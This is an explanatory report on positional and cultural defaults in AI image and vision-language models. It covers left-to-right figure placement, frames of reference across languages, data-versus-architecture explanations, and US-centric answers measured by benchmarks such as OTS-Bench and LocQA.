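| GPT-Image | 86.4 | 93.2% | 79.5% | 15.3% |
| Nano Banana | 81.0 | 90.5% | 93.2% | 17.6% |

SDXL, the oldest design in the group, had the weakest left-to-right default. The newest models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

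### When word order gives the wrong picture

On a clock face, the 9 is on the left and the 3 is on the right. A prompt for "digit 9 and digit 3 on a standard clock face" names them in left-to-right order, and a prompt for "digit 3 and digit 9" reverses that order, but the correct picture is the same for both. Across all 400 pairs of this kind, which also include car pedals and keyboard keys, accuracy was between 79.5% and 93.6% when the word order matched the correct layout, and between 14.1% and 28.2% when the word order was reversed.

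Knowledge of the correct clock layout seems to have had very little influence on these pictures, even if the same companies' chatbots could say where the 3 goes. A model with no information about clocks that put the first-named digit on the left 85% of the time would be right for 85% of the matching prompts and 15% of the reversed ones, an average of 50%. The nine models' averages across the two versions range from 47% to 56%.

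Ordinary prompts might produce fewer errors, because Zhang and colleagues used AI agents to search for pairs that would expose the habit. They then checked the pairs by hand. The automatic judge probably did not exaggerate the problem. On a sample of reversed prompts, it accepted 12.5% of the images as correct, while human annotators accepted 9.2%.

Specifying left and right in the prompt doesn't always help. In one failure shown by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt specified a progress bar with 0% on the right and 100% on the left, and the model drew it the other way round. Designers usually mirror progress bars for Arabic interfaces, so the prompt described a right-to-left design, apparently by accident. Both the prompt's word order and the usual English layout could have led the model to draw the bar as it did. This single example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how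 often such failures happen.

In the other 2,200 cases in OTS-Bench, a model has to edit an existing picture. Half of these cases leave open which figure should do something. For example, the picture might show a cat on the left and a dog on the right, with an instruction to show one animal sleeping. Models tended to choose the figure on the left. Scores ranged from 35.4 for GPT-Image to 83.4 for Qwen-Image, which means that 68% to 92% of the usable edits, depending on the model, fell on one side. Word order can't explain the choice, because the instruction names neither animal. This result is the closest in the two studies to the spatial agency bias.

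The judging rules for these edits slightly favoured the left figure. The judge was to choose the left figure if it merely showed the action more prominently, but the right figure only if it alone performed the action. This could inflate the scores, although human annotators found even stronger one-sidedness than the judge did on the sample both labelled (68.7 against 63.9).

In the remaining edits, the instruction specifies what each animal is doing, for example that the dog is sleeping and the cat is jumping. Reversing the order of the two animals in the instruction lowered accuracy by only 4 to 15 points. Word order matters much less when the picture already shows where each animal is.

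### Why the two studies disagree about DALL-E 3

DALL-E 3 put the first-named figure on the left in 85% of images in OTS-Bench. In *Human asymmetries in AI art*, it did so in 62% of images for active and passive sentences combined. For active sentences alone, it put that figure on the left and right about equally often.

FLUX.1-dev shows the same drop, from 94% in OTS-Bench to 71%, so most of this gap is not specific to DALL-E 3. Both studies put DALL-E 3 about nine percentage points below FLUX.1-dev, but they disagree about how strong the habit is overall. The most likely reason is that their prompts described different kinds of scenes. A prompt about a chicken and a parrot doing separate things gives a model little basis for placing them except word order. In a chase or a medical examination, placement can also depend on other patterns in the training pictures, such as where doctors usually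 stand. The studies also differed in image style, since one asked for simple sketches, and in whether people or a model judged the results.

Oddly, DALL-E 3 followed word order in 71% of the passive sentences but only 54% of the active ones. Rewriting may have contributed. OpenAI's system often rewrites a prompt before DALL-E 3 draws it, and it kept doing so after Marklová and Delucchi Danhier told it not to. It turned a sentence about a doctor and a patient into "The South Asian female doctor is examining the Middle Eastern male patient", and it once turned a passive sentence into an active one. The researchers replaced 38 images whose prompts had changed too much, but kept those where the system had only added details such as ethnicity. They also had to replace a clown and a queen with a puppy and a kitten, because the system kept rewording or rejecting the original pair.

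Zhang and colleagues don't report how they handled prompt rewriting. If the system reordered some of their prompts too, the true effect of word order on DALL-E 3 would be stronger than 85%, which would widen the gap between the studies. Rewriting that preserved the order of the figures can't easily explain why agents tended toward the right in the other study. Running both sets of prompts through the same model and saving every rewritten version would show how much of the difference comes from the sentences.

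### In front of the ball, or behind it?

Languages also differ in the viewpoint, or frame of reference, that gives words such as "left" and "behind" their meaning. Suppose a red ball is farther from the viewer than a blue ball. An English speaker says the red ball is behind the blue one, as if the blue ball were facing the viewer. A speaker of Hausa, a West African language, would usually say the red ball is in front, as if the blue ball were facing the same way as the viewer. Tamil speakers usually treat the blue ball like a person facing the viewer, so its left is the viewer's right.

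| Where the red ball is | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer to the viewer than the blue ball | in front | in front | behind |
| Farther from the viewer than the blue ball | behind | behind | in front |
| On the viewer's left | left | right | left |

None of these is more correct than the others, which makes the choice a good test of a cultural default. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, built such a test, called COMFORT. They showed vision-language models computer-generated scenes and asked yes-or-no questions about where one object was in relation to another. Then they compared each model's probability of answering "yes" with the probability expected under each convention,

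expected probability = (cos θ + 1) / 2

where θ is the angle between the object's actual direction and the direction in the question. If the question is whether the ball is in front, the expected probability is 1 when the ball is exactly in front, 0.5 when it is directly to one side and 0 when it is exactly behind. The conventions disagree about which direction counts as "in front", so they give different expected probabilities for the same scene. The root-mean-square difference between the model's probabilities and the expected ones, multiplied by 100, is the error. The convention with the lowest error is the one that the model's answers fit best.

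In English, most of the nine models followed the English convention. Lee and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 109 languages, using machine-translated questions that did not specify a viewpoint. Its answers in Tamil and Hausa fit the English convention better than those languages' own conventions. In Tamil, its error was 40.4 under the English convention and 55.2 under the Tamil one, and in Hausa the corresponding figures were 41.0 and 53.0. Its answers also favored the viewer's own frame in nearly all the other languages. In a few, such as Amharic and Konkani, they were close to random.

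However, GPT-4o may have been unable to answer any other way. When the researchers told the models in English to take the viewpoint of another person or object in the scene, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that can't take another viewpoint on request will give English-style answers in Tamil whatever it has learned about Tamil speakers, so the result may reflect a missing ability more than a default. Machine translation may also have produced unnatural words for the directions, which adds some doubt. Hausa speakers can also use the English-style reading, although they favour it less.

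GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer tests have mostly looked at viewpoint without comparing conventions across languages. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts for *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* Each pair describes the same layout, once from the viewer's standpoint and once from that of an object in the scene. All 22 image models did worse with the object's standpoint. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 fell from 68.2% to 38.2%, and the best model on the object-standpoint prompts, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0, reached 44.3%. In one example, a man facing the viewer was supposed to hold chopsticks in his left hand, but the model put them on the left of the picture, which is his right side.

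Models that answer questions about pictures also still have trouble with viewpoint. *Frame Evidence* (2026) asks about the same set of images from three different frames and gives credit only if all three answers are right. The strongest setup answered half of the whole test correctly but solved only 3 of the 48 three-question groups. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each answer right would solve about six.

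Two other 2026 tests do compare languages. *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use words such as "this" and "that" in four languages. Languages divide near from far in different ways; Japanese, for instance, has a separate word for things near the listener. The models chose these words differently from people, especially when the choice depended on distance.

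In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) described household scenes to 13 language models in eight languages. Excluding the smallest model, every model scored less than half as well on questions about viewpoint as on simple facts about objects, in every language where the comparison was possible. Native speakers who read the same kind of description and couldn't take notes got none of the viewpoint questions right. Such tests may therefore measure how much a reader can hold in mind as well as which frame of reference the reader prefers. Pan and colleagues also varied the order of mention to look for a reading-direction bias, but their test used only words, so it can't show where a model would place figures in a picture.

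### Prompts and pages in right-to-left scripts

Marklová and Delucchi Danhier wanted to know whether their result would reverse in Hebrew, but a pilot showed that neither of their models was suitable for testing this. DALL-E 3 translated Hebrew and German prompts into English before drawing them, so a Hebrew prompt would have tested English again. FLUX.1 responded to Hebrew with generic Middle Eastern scenes, such as local architecture or people at a market, whatever the sentence described. In terms of the context prior, the Hebrew script determined which part of the world FLUX.1 drew. The model did only a little better in German, where "The cat is chasing the mouse" often produced a cat alone, two cats, or a cat with a dog.

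Some later systems can write in right-to-left scripts. In an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *systematic RTL layout issue in Arabic image/document generation*, a user describes pages with correct Arabic text but a left-to-right layout. Section 1 appeared to the left of section 2, so an Arabic reader would come to section 2 first. The user also wanted columns, tables and form fields mirrored. The post doesn't name the model, and one complaint isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, but it illustrates how a system can get the direction of the writing right and still use an English page design.

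Benchmarks have begun to include right-to-left scripts, but for other purposes. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) tests whether models can edit the text inside images in 12 languages, including Arabic and Hebrew. It doesn't record where people or animals stand. As of December 2026, no published test seems to prompt an image model with the same scene in English and in a right-to-left language and compare the positions of the figures.

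Such a test would be fairly easy to run on a model that follows Arabic or Hebrew without translating it first. The researchers would need to save any rewritten prompts, use both active and passive sentences, and let the characters swap roles. The outcome is hard to predict. Computers store Hebrew text in reading order, so the first word of a sentence reaches the model first, just as in English, and nothing in the input marks it as on the right. A model that places figures from left to right in the order they are named would therefore do the same in Hebrew. But a model trained on many pictures with Hebrew captions might put the first-named figure on the right, if the people who composed those pictures did so.

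The effect to look for could be small. *Human asymmetries in AI art* reports that the Arabic speakers in Maass and Russo's study put the agent on the right in 61% of their drawings. A model that matched this rate would be a little over two standard errors from an even split after 100 independent images, and more than four after 400.

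## Is the left-to-right default learned from culture or built into the model?

The evidence suggests that image models learn the left-to-right default mainly from their training data. The first thing named in a web caption is usually on the left of the picture, and a little extra training on mirrored pictures considerably weakens the default. Vision-language models have a related tendency to start on the left when they describe an image. One study attributes this to the models' architecture, but its main test doesn't rule out the training data. Training a model from scratch on mirrored pictures would largely settle the question for both kinds of model, but nobody seems to have done it.

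### Four explanations and what they predict

Two of the explanations concern data. People who compose pictures may put the main figure on the left, and captions may name the main figure first. Or caption writers may start with whatever is on the left. Either habit would produce captions whose word order matches the layout, and either could be cultural. In the picture-naming study by Dolscheid and colleagues, German adults tended to start on the left and Arabic speakers on the right.

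The other two concern how a model processes an image. A vision-language model cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and usually passes them to its language model in raster order, which is left to right along each row, starting at the top. Language models use causal attention, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The part of the image that a patch can draw on therefore grows from only itself at the top left to the whole image at the bottom right.

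Position encoding gives the network each token's position. In RoPE, a common form, tokens tend to influence each other less the further apart they are, so image patches far from the question's words may affect the answer less.

Patch order matters less in diffusion models because they work on the whole picture at once. They still need some form of position information to tell left from right.

The table shows whether the default should move to the right if researchers trained a new model with one change, assuming that the explanation in each row is the only cause.

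| Explanation | Mirror the images, keep the captions | Keep the images, use captions by Arabic speakers | Feed in patches from right to left | Reverse the position codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits of people who compose pictures | Yes | No | No | No |
| Habits of people who write captions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Patch order | No | No | Yes | No |
| Position encoding | No | No | No | Yes |

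### Word order and layout in web captions

Zhang and colleagues looked for the pattern in two public collections of captioned web images, LAION-2B-en-aesthetic and DataComp-Large, as stand-ins for the training data of current image models. They used a program to select captions that named two visible things joined by "and" or by a word such as "beside". Qwen3-VL-8B, which they also used as the judge for OTS-Bench, discarded pictures in which the two things weren't clearly side by side, then identified the one on the left in the rest. The first-named thing was on the left in 89.2% of 23,020 LAION pairs and 87.2% of 10,150 DataComp pairs.

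The count used only the judge's labels. The judge answered "A" or "B", so if A always stood for the first-named thing, any tendency to answer "A" would inflate the result. The error is probably small, though, because on a sample of generated pictures that both people and the judge labelled, the judge marked the first-named figure as being on the left in 97.1% of usable cases and people did so in 95.2%.

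Six of the nine image models in OTS-Bench put the first-named figure on the left more often than either collection of captions does. Kling v2 falls between the two collections, and SDXL and DALL-E 3 are below both. FLUX.1-dev follows the pattern 94.4% of the time, with about half as many exceptions as the captions. Most of the models seem to copy the pattern from their training data and amplify it somewhat. One possible reason for the amplification is that people usually run image models with "guidance", a setting that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied. The comparison is rough, because the captions describe different scenes from the test prompts and the models' real training data may differ from both collections.

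The count can't separate the two explanations based on the training data. Photographers usually take a picture before anyone captions it, which suggests that the caption writers' habits matter more, at least for photographs. But conventional poses combined with set phrases could produce the same figures. The LAION collection contains only English captions, so the count also can't show whether the pattern is cultural. Repeating it with captions that Arabic or Hebrew speakers wrote themselves would be an easy next step.

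### Fine-tuning on mirrored pictures

Zhang and colleagues then tried to break the link between word order and layout. They collected 2,000 captioned pictures, each showing two things side by side, and added a mirrored copy of every picture under the same caption, so that the first-named thing was on the left exactly half the time. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image on this data by training a small set of added weights, and left the text encoder (the part that reads the prompt) unchanged.

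FLUX.1-dev's score fell from 88.8 to 47.4, and Qwen-Image's from 91.6 to 50.8. The table converts these scores to percentages, assuming the remaining preference is still for the left. The accuracy figures cover things that have a correct arrangement, such as the digits on a clock face.

| Model | First-named figure on the left | Accuracy when word order matches the correct layout | Accuracy when word order contradicts it |
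|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 94.4% | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | 73.7% | 83.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-Image, original | 95.8% | 81.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen-Image, fine-tuned | 75.4% | 84.7% | 57.7% |

After training on the mirrored pictures, average accuracy over the two word orders rose from 52% to 66% for FLUX.1-dev and from 55% to 71% for Qwen-Image. Those pictures showed every layout both ways round, so they can't have taught the models where the 3 belongs on a clock. The models had apparently already learned something about correct layouts, but their tendency to follow word order had masked it. The generated pictures looked no worse after training, according to an automatic quality score.

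This experiment shows that data can weaken the left-to-right preference, but it doesn't prove that data caused it, since extra training might also overcome a preference that came from the architecture. The preference that remained is also hard to interpret. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps of one picture each, about two and a half passes through the 4,000 pictures, so the remaining preference could be left over from the original training.

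A better reason to think the data is the main cause is that, before training, nothing in a diffusion model is known to connect being named first with being on the left. The model has to learn that link, and training teaches it only if captions tend to name the left-hand object first. If every picture appeared with its mirror image under the same caption, a model that fitted the data perfectly would have no preference for either side, whatever its position encoding.

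Architecture can still affect how much of the pattern a model picks up. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two text encoders, T5 and CLIP, preserve each noun's role in a caption. A classifier could recover the roles in new captions from T5's output but not from CLIP's. SDXL uses only CLIP encoders, whereas FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also use T5. If SDXL's encoders lose some of the word order, that could help explain its comparatively weak bias, but these models differ in many other ways.

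Chang and colleagues also trained small image models from scratch on photographs of two objects, with captions such as "Mug right of bowl". They varied how evenly each object appeared on the left and right. When every object appeared equally often on both sides, the model drew 48.6% of new combinations correctly, compared with 10.2% for a less balanced training set with similar coverage. The most common error across their models was to draw the right objects in the wrong order. The experiment shows that an image model can learn a positional imbalance from its data strongly enough to override the prompt, but it doesn't measure a default, because the captions specified the layout.

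### When the layout is decided

Because diffusion models remove noise in steps, Zhang and colleagues could test when word order takes effect in FLUX.1-dev. They chose 500 cases where the layout followed the prompt and regenerated each picture, swapping the order of the two figures in the prompt partway through.

When they made the swap at step 1, only 23% to 25% of the pictures followed the new order. The share was 6% to 11% at step 3 and 1% to 2% at step 5. The first steps set the broad composition and the later ones add detail, so the figures' positions were already set by step 5.

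In a second test, the model began with a prompt such as "two people in a park" and switched to "a man and a woman in a park" a few steps later. When the switch came at step 2, the score fell from between 85 and 90 to between 16 and 22, or roughly a 60/40 split. It rose again with later switches, to about 40 at step 5. This rise is puzzling if the layout no longer depends on word order by then. One possible explanation is a fixed preference, such as putting men on the left, which the score can't distinguish from an effect of word order.

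Switching prompts is a practical way to reduce the bias without retraining. But it provides little evidence about whether the bias comes from data or architecture, because the early steps determine the layout in either case.

### The Arabic-tuned model

*Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument for architecture. The researchers joined 50 pairs of pictures side by side and made a second version of each pair with the pictures swapped, so that the content couldn't explain a preference for one side. They then gave two vision-language models the prompt "Describe the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B and AIN, a model tuned for Arabic, which is read right to left, both described the left picture first in 97% of cases. The researchers concluded that reading direction was not the primary cause and that the architecture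 probably was.

That conclusion would hold only if AIN had learned from people who describe pictures from right to left, and most of its data came from elsewhere. The developers adapted AIN from an existing model, Qwen2-VL-7B, using a mixture of Arabic and English examples (Heakl, Ghaboura and colleagues, 2025, *AIN*). Only 35% of the Arabic data was originally Arabic, and the rest was translated from English datasets, according to *What it takes to teach a machine to see in Arabic*, an article from MBZUAI, the university that led the project. A translator who turns "a cat and a dog" into Arabic will normally still put the cat first, so if English-speaking annotators began on the left, the Arabic translations do too.

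Arabic text alone wouldn't teach the model to start on the right either, because computers store it in reading order. AIN did learn to read Arabic writing in images, which means following each line from right to left, but it evidently didn't apply that direction to pairs of photographs. This part of the result best supports Chaudhary and colleagues.

The study also gives its instruction only in English and mentions no Arabic version, so AIN was probably answering in English, its left-to-right language. For people who read both left-to-right and right-to-left scripts, the language they hear can change the direction in which they imagine a scene, so an Arabic prompt would have been a fairer test.

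The study can't show whether Arabic tuning changed anything, because it never gave the neutral prompt to Qwen2-VL-7B, the model AIN was tuned from. If Qwen2-VL-7B had been tested and had started on the left in all 100 images, a drop to 97 after tuning would be too small to interpret, but the study would at least have a before-and-after comparison.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested other models, but they told those models which direction to use and compared the lengths of the left-to-right and right-to-left descriptions. InternVL2-8B wrote 473 more characters on average when going left to right, while GPT-5 Nano wrote only 3 more. These differences in length don't show which picture a model would have described first if given no direction.

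These differences also depended heavily on the task. The difference for InternVL2-8B shrank from 473 characters to 34 when the prompt specified a format with separate fields for the two pictures. With screenshots of websites, GPT-5 Nano wrote 180 fewer characters when going from left to right. A preference fixed by the architecture shouldn't vary so much with the prompt and the type of picture.

Chaudhary and colleagues also checked the annotator instructions for two large datasets, PixMo and Visual Genome, and found no rule about starting on the left. But they acknowledge that people can start there without being told to, and that a model trained from scratch on right-to-left data would give stronger evidence.

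### Patch order and position encoding

The order of image patches affects how a vision-language model behaves. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a model, one with the usual raster order and one with the order reversed. They pasted an object into different parts of a picture and asked each model whether it was there. The ordinary model did better when the object was in the lower part of the picture, and the reversed model when it was in the upper part. Xing and colleagues attributed the difference to RoPE, because each model did worse on the patches furthest from the question in the sequence.

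This intervention changed the architecture, but its clear effect was on accuracy along the vertical axis. A model could recognise objects equally well on both sides and still describe the left side first.

Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that position encoding may cause the left-first habit, and cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in support. But in the 2026 revision of that work, *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025), Zhu, Bai and colleagues say RoPE's weakening with distance is an unlikely cause and suspect causal attention instead. They placed a picture in each cell of a three-by-three grid in turn, with eight others in the other cells, and asked whether anything in the grid matched a caption. Accuracy varied with the picture's position, but not in line with its distance from the question. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) supports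 their suspicion for prompts with several images. Changing causal attention so that the model's processing of the images no longer depended on their order made accuracy more even across positions.

Zhu and colleagues' results also allow a check for a left-side advantage. The table averages their accuracy figures separately for the three cells in the left column and the three in the right, assuming they numbered the cells row by row.

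| Model | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.3% | 82.8% |

Neither side has a consistent advantage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which described the left picture first 97% of the time in the other study, recognised pictures on the left and right almost equally well. Its left-first order is therefore unlikely to come from better recognition on the left. It seems more like a default starting point for descriptions, which a model could learn from captions.

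### Reversing the reading order inside a model

Researchers have also looked for that choice inside the network. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that Qwen2-VL-7B, the model that AIN started from, describes a group of objects in two stages. It first uses the objects already mentioned to work out the position of the next one, then retrieves the colour and shape at that position. When they swapped the internal position codes of two objects, the model usually reported the other object's colour.

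In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) describe a way to reverse a model's reading order. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels in a row, each panel marked with a random letter, and asked for the letter on a particular panel. They then repeated the question with the words "Read the comic in reverse" added, which made the model count from the right. They recorded the network's internal activity for both prompts and averaged the difference over 500 such pairs. This gave them a list of numbers for each layer of the network, which they call a "read-in-reverse" direction.

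Adding this direction to the model's activity made it count from the right with an ordinary prompt, just as the instruction had, but only when the direction was added in layers 20 to 28 of the model's 36. In free descriptions, the model normally told the story from left to right, but with the direction added, 65% of its descriptions began with the last panel. The researchers tried the same method for all 720 orders of six panels. It worked well only for the reverse order (91.3%, against about 40% for the others), even though the model could follow any order when the prompt spelled it out.

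They also identified 100 of the model's 1,152 attention heads as "gaze heads". Attention heads are the components that determine which tokens the model draws on. The gaze heads focus on whichever panel the model is describing, and move backwards through the strip when it describes the panels in reverse. Forcing them to focus on a chosen panel made the model's answer match that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance.

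Patch order and position encoding stayed the same throughout, so neither forces this model to begin on the left. But reversing the model's order doesn't explain why it goes left to right by default. The model could have learned this from captions and Western comics, or that order could be easiest because the patches arrive that way. Researchers might be able to tell these explanations apart by measuring whether an Arabic prompt, or a page of Japanese comics, shifts the model's activity along the "reverse" direction without any instruction. Gandikota and Bau don't report such a test.

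### The missing experiment

The cleanest test would be to train two otherwise identical models from scratch, one on the original pictures and the other on mirrored copies. Both sets would have the same captions, except that the mirrored set would swap "left" and "right" wherever they describe the layout. The researchers would need to remove pictures containing writing, since mirrored letters would make the second model's task harder. They would also need to turn off random mirroring, which some developers use to add variety to training pictures.

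The same algebra that separated agency from first mention in the human drawings would separate data from architecture. Let D be the pull of the data towards the left, and R the pull of the architecture. Then

log-odds(first-named on left) = D + R, for the model trained on normal pictures

log-odds(first-named on left) = −D + R, for the model trained on mirrored ones

Suppose the first model behaves like FLUX.1-dev and puts the first-named figure on the left 94.4% of the time. If the second model does so 5.6% of the time, R is zero and the training data explains the whole preference. If the second does so 10% of the time, D is 2.51 and R is 0.31, so the architecture also contributes a small bias. If both models do so 94.4% of the time, D is zero. For a vision-language model, one would count how often it describes the left side first.

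The experiment needn't take much compute, since Chang and colleagues' models had only 350 to 470 million parameters. *Reading Recognition in the Wild* (2025) reports a simple version of the mirror test on another kind of system, which uses people's eye movements to detect whether they are reading. Without right-to-left examples in its training data, the detector did badly when people read Arabic. Mirroring the eye movements improved its performance, which suggests that it had learned a left-to-right pattern from its data.

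Mirroring would separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, but it wouldn't show that the pattern in the data is cultural. People may have a slight leftward bias whatever language they read. To test for culture, researchers would need English and Arabic speakers to caption the same pictures in their own words, and then train a separate model on each set of captions. They could also train a second pair of models, each on pictures composed by one of the groups. Even if the results pointed to the architecture, culture might still have played a part, because the engineers who chose raster order followed the layout of an English page, knowingly or not.

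A default that resembles a culture's convention may therefore have another source. The best evidence for a cultural origin is that the default changes when only the cultural source of the data changes. If the default stays the same, that counts against a cultural origin only when the two models learned from different people, and the comparison with AIN does not meet this condition.

Architecture probably doesn't explain most other defaults, since nothing in a network's design favours writing the month first or making pumpkins orange. But it can distort the tests researchers use to find them. Zhu and colleagues note that language models acting as judges tend to favour the earlier of two answers, whatever its quality. If a questionnaire always lists the American option first, a model with this tendency will appear to have American defaults.

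## What does a model assume when the prompt names no country?

Models usually assume a country where people speak the language of the prompt. For English prompts, they most often assume the United States. In other languages, they often add the American answer to the local one and sometimes give only the American one. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies: a test of short factual questions in 12 languages, and an audit of how models answer prompts about law and public services in English and Chinese.

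### Leaving out the country

Both studies follow the same basic steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers differ from place to place, such as the legal drinking age.
2. Remove every clue to the place, including the names of countries, laws and agencies.
3. Ask each question in more than one language, with no earlier conversation for the model to draw on.
4. Record which country's answer the model gives, or whether it lists several or stays general.

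*SituatedQA* (2021) found that question-answering systems mostly answered as if the person asking were in the United States or India. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) prints a language model's replies to questions whose reference answer was that it depends on the country. When asked the minimum age for buying alcohol, the model replied that in the United States you must be 21. When asked the voting age, it replied 18 without naming a country, so a reader abroad can't spot the assumption as they can in the alcohol answer.

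The hardest step is thinking of the questions, because people rarely notice their own conventions. Mor-Lan and colleagues started their test, LocQA, with about a dozen examples and asked bilingual annotators to propose more. A Hebrew speaker who knows that the working week starts on Sunday in Israel might think to ask which day it starts, while someone who has always worked from Monday to Friday has little reason to. The final list includes that question and others about the usual telephone greeting, the shape of a stop sign, and whether one word covers both a group of storks and a group of elephants (English has "flock" and "herd").

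The annotators also had instructions to keep the country ambiguous. Questions had to avoid phrases such as "your country", which would imply that the model lives somewhere. Translators had to keep general words general, so a Hebrew question about parliament used the word for any parliament instead of "Knesset", which would have identified the country as Israel.

LocQA has 44 questions in 12 languages. For each language, annotators wrote down the correct answer in every country they covered, from 20 countries for Spanish to one each for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. That makes 2,156 answers across 49 locales, counting a country twice if it has two of the languages. A second annotator checked each answer. Every question had to have a definite answer and translate easily, which excluded many defaults, such as what a model puts in a story about a wedding.

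### Scoring a coincidental match

A model that gives the American answer in another language hasn't necessarily assumed the United States. According to LocQA, the drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the matches that would occur anyway:

US bias = (share of questions where the model's answer includes the US answer) − (share of local answers that are the same as the US answer)

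When a language has several countries and half of them agree with the United States on a question, that question adds half a match to the expected share. The score is an average over the 11 languages other than English.

Here is an example with four of the questions in Italian and invented replies.

| Question | US answer | Italian answer | Model's reply | Includes the US answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
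| National emergency number | 911 | 112 | 112 | No |
| National currency | US dollar | Euro | Euro | No |
| Legal drinking age | 21 | 18 | 18 in Italy, 21 in the US | Yes |
| Shape of a stop sign | Octagon | Octagon | Octagon | Yes |

The model's replies include the US answer in two of four cases, or 50%. One of the four Italian answers matches the American one, so the expected share is 25% and the US bias is 0.25. The octagon doesn't affect the score because it counts toward both the observed and expected shares. The whole 0.25 comes from the drinking age, although the model got Italy's right.

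A separate regional score measures which countries a model favours within one language:

regional score = (country's share of the matches in the model's answers) / (country's expected share)

Suppose Brazil and Portugal differ on three questions, and a model asked in Portuguese gives the Brazilian answer twice and the Portuguese answer once. Brazil gets 2/3 of the matches and Portugal gets 1/3. If the model picked a country at random each time, each would get 1/2 on average. A country's score is its actual share divided by this expected share, so Brazil scores 1.33 and Portugal 0.67, and a score of 1 is the average under random choice. An answer that several countries share counts for all of them.

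However, countries don't all score 1 when a model lists every correct answer. If two of three countries share an answer, listing both answers gives those two countries 0.83 each and the third 1.67. Countries with unusual rules therefore get higher regional scores when a model lists many answers. This may inflate the United States' score among English-speaking countries, since few others set the drinking age at 21.

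### American answers in other languages

Mor-Lan and colleagues tested 32 models and found an average US bias of 0.24. The American answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

The American answers came in several forms:

- **Intrusion** (17.5% of replies). The model gives the right local answer and adds the American one. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model said that it depended on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.
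- **Selection** (8.7%). Several countries share the language, and the model picks an answer that is right for some of them and also for the United States. In Spanish, "911" is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain.
- **Erasure** (6.5%). The American answer replaces the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date of the American one.
- **Framing** (1.4%). The model explains the local answer by comparing it with the United States or English.

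Nearly three-quarters of LocQA's US bias score comes from intrusion, in which an American answer appears next to a correct local one. Not counting intrusion as bias lowers the average score from 0.24 to about 0.07, which is roughly the rate of erasure.

The Korean reply about phone codes is a reasonable response to an ambiguous question, and it mentions Japan as well. Adding the United States would be a clear sign of an American default if models added it much more often than other foreign countries. LocQA can't show whether they do, because its scoring counts only the American answer and the answers for countries where the language is spoken. Listing Britain, France and Brazil in a Korean reply would not affect the score.

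LocQA counts the United States as one of its 20 Spanish-speaking locales, which is reasonable given how many Americans speak Spanish. But a model that listed the correct answer for all 20 locales in response to each Spanish question would almost always include the American answer, and so would appear heavily biased toward the United States.

A model can also get a low score for US bias by giving neither a local answer nor the American one. The scoring found neither in 18.2% of replies, with rates ranging from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave more of these replies tended to have lower US bias. When Mor-Lan and colleagues excluded these replies, the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same (a rank correlation of 0.81). Other tests have the same problem. In the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about cities when the prompt gave no cultural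 context.

The scoring relied on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It agreed with human annotators on 92% of 80 sampled judgements, and using GPT-5-mini instead produced almost identical US-bias scores across models (a correlation of 0.99). This is good evidence that the ranking of models doesn't depend on the choice of judge, but weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because two judges can make the same mistakes.

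US bias varied widely by type of question. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, such as the currency or emergency number, but only 0.05 for law and 0.07 for leisure and culture. The last two categories have just three questions each. The law score was also limited because more than half of the local answers matched the American one.

When Mor-Lan and colleagues then named the country in the prompt, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", some of the models' mistakes were still American answers. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger *share* of American answers among their errors (a correlation of 0.64), though not necessarily a larger number. In an invented example, a model with 30 American answers among 300 errors has a share of 10%, while a better model with 20 among 100 has a share of 20%. The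 count of American answers is slightly too high, because the judge was told to flag the American answer even when a reply mentioned it only for comparison. Still, when the prompt names a country, American answers can't come from uncertainty about which country the user meant.

### Large countries and small ones

Within each language, models tended to favour the same countries. When asked in Spanish, they favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in English they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

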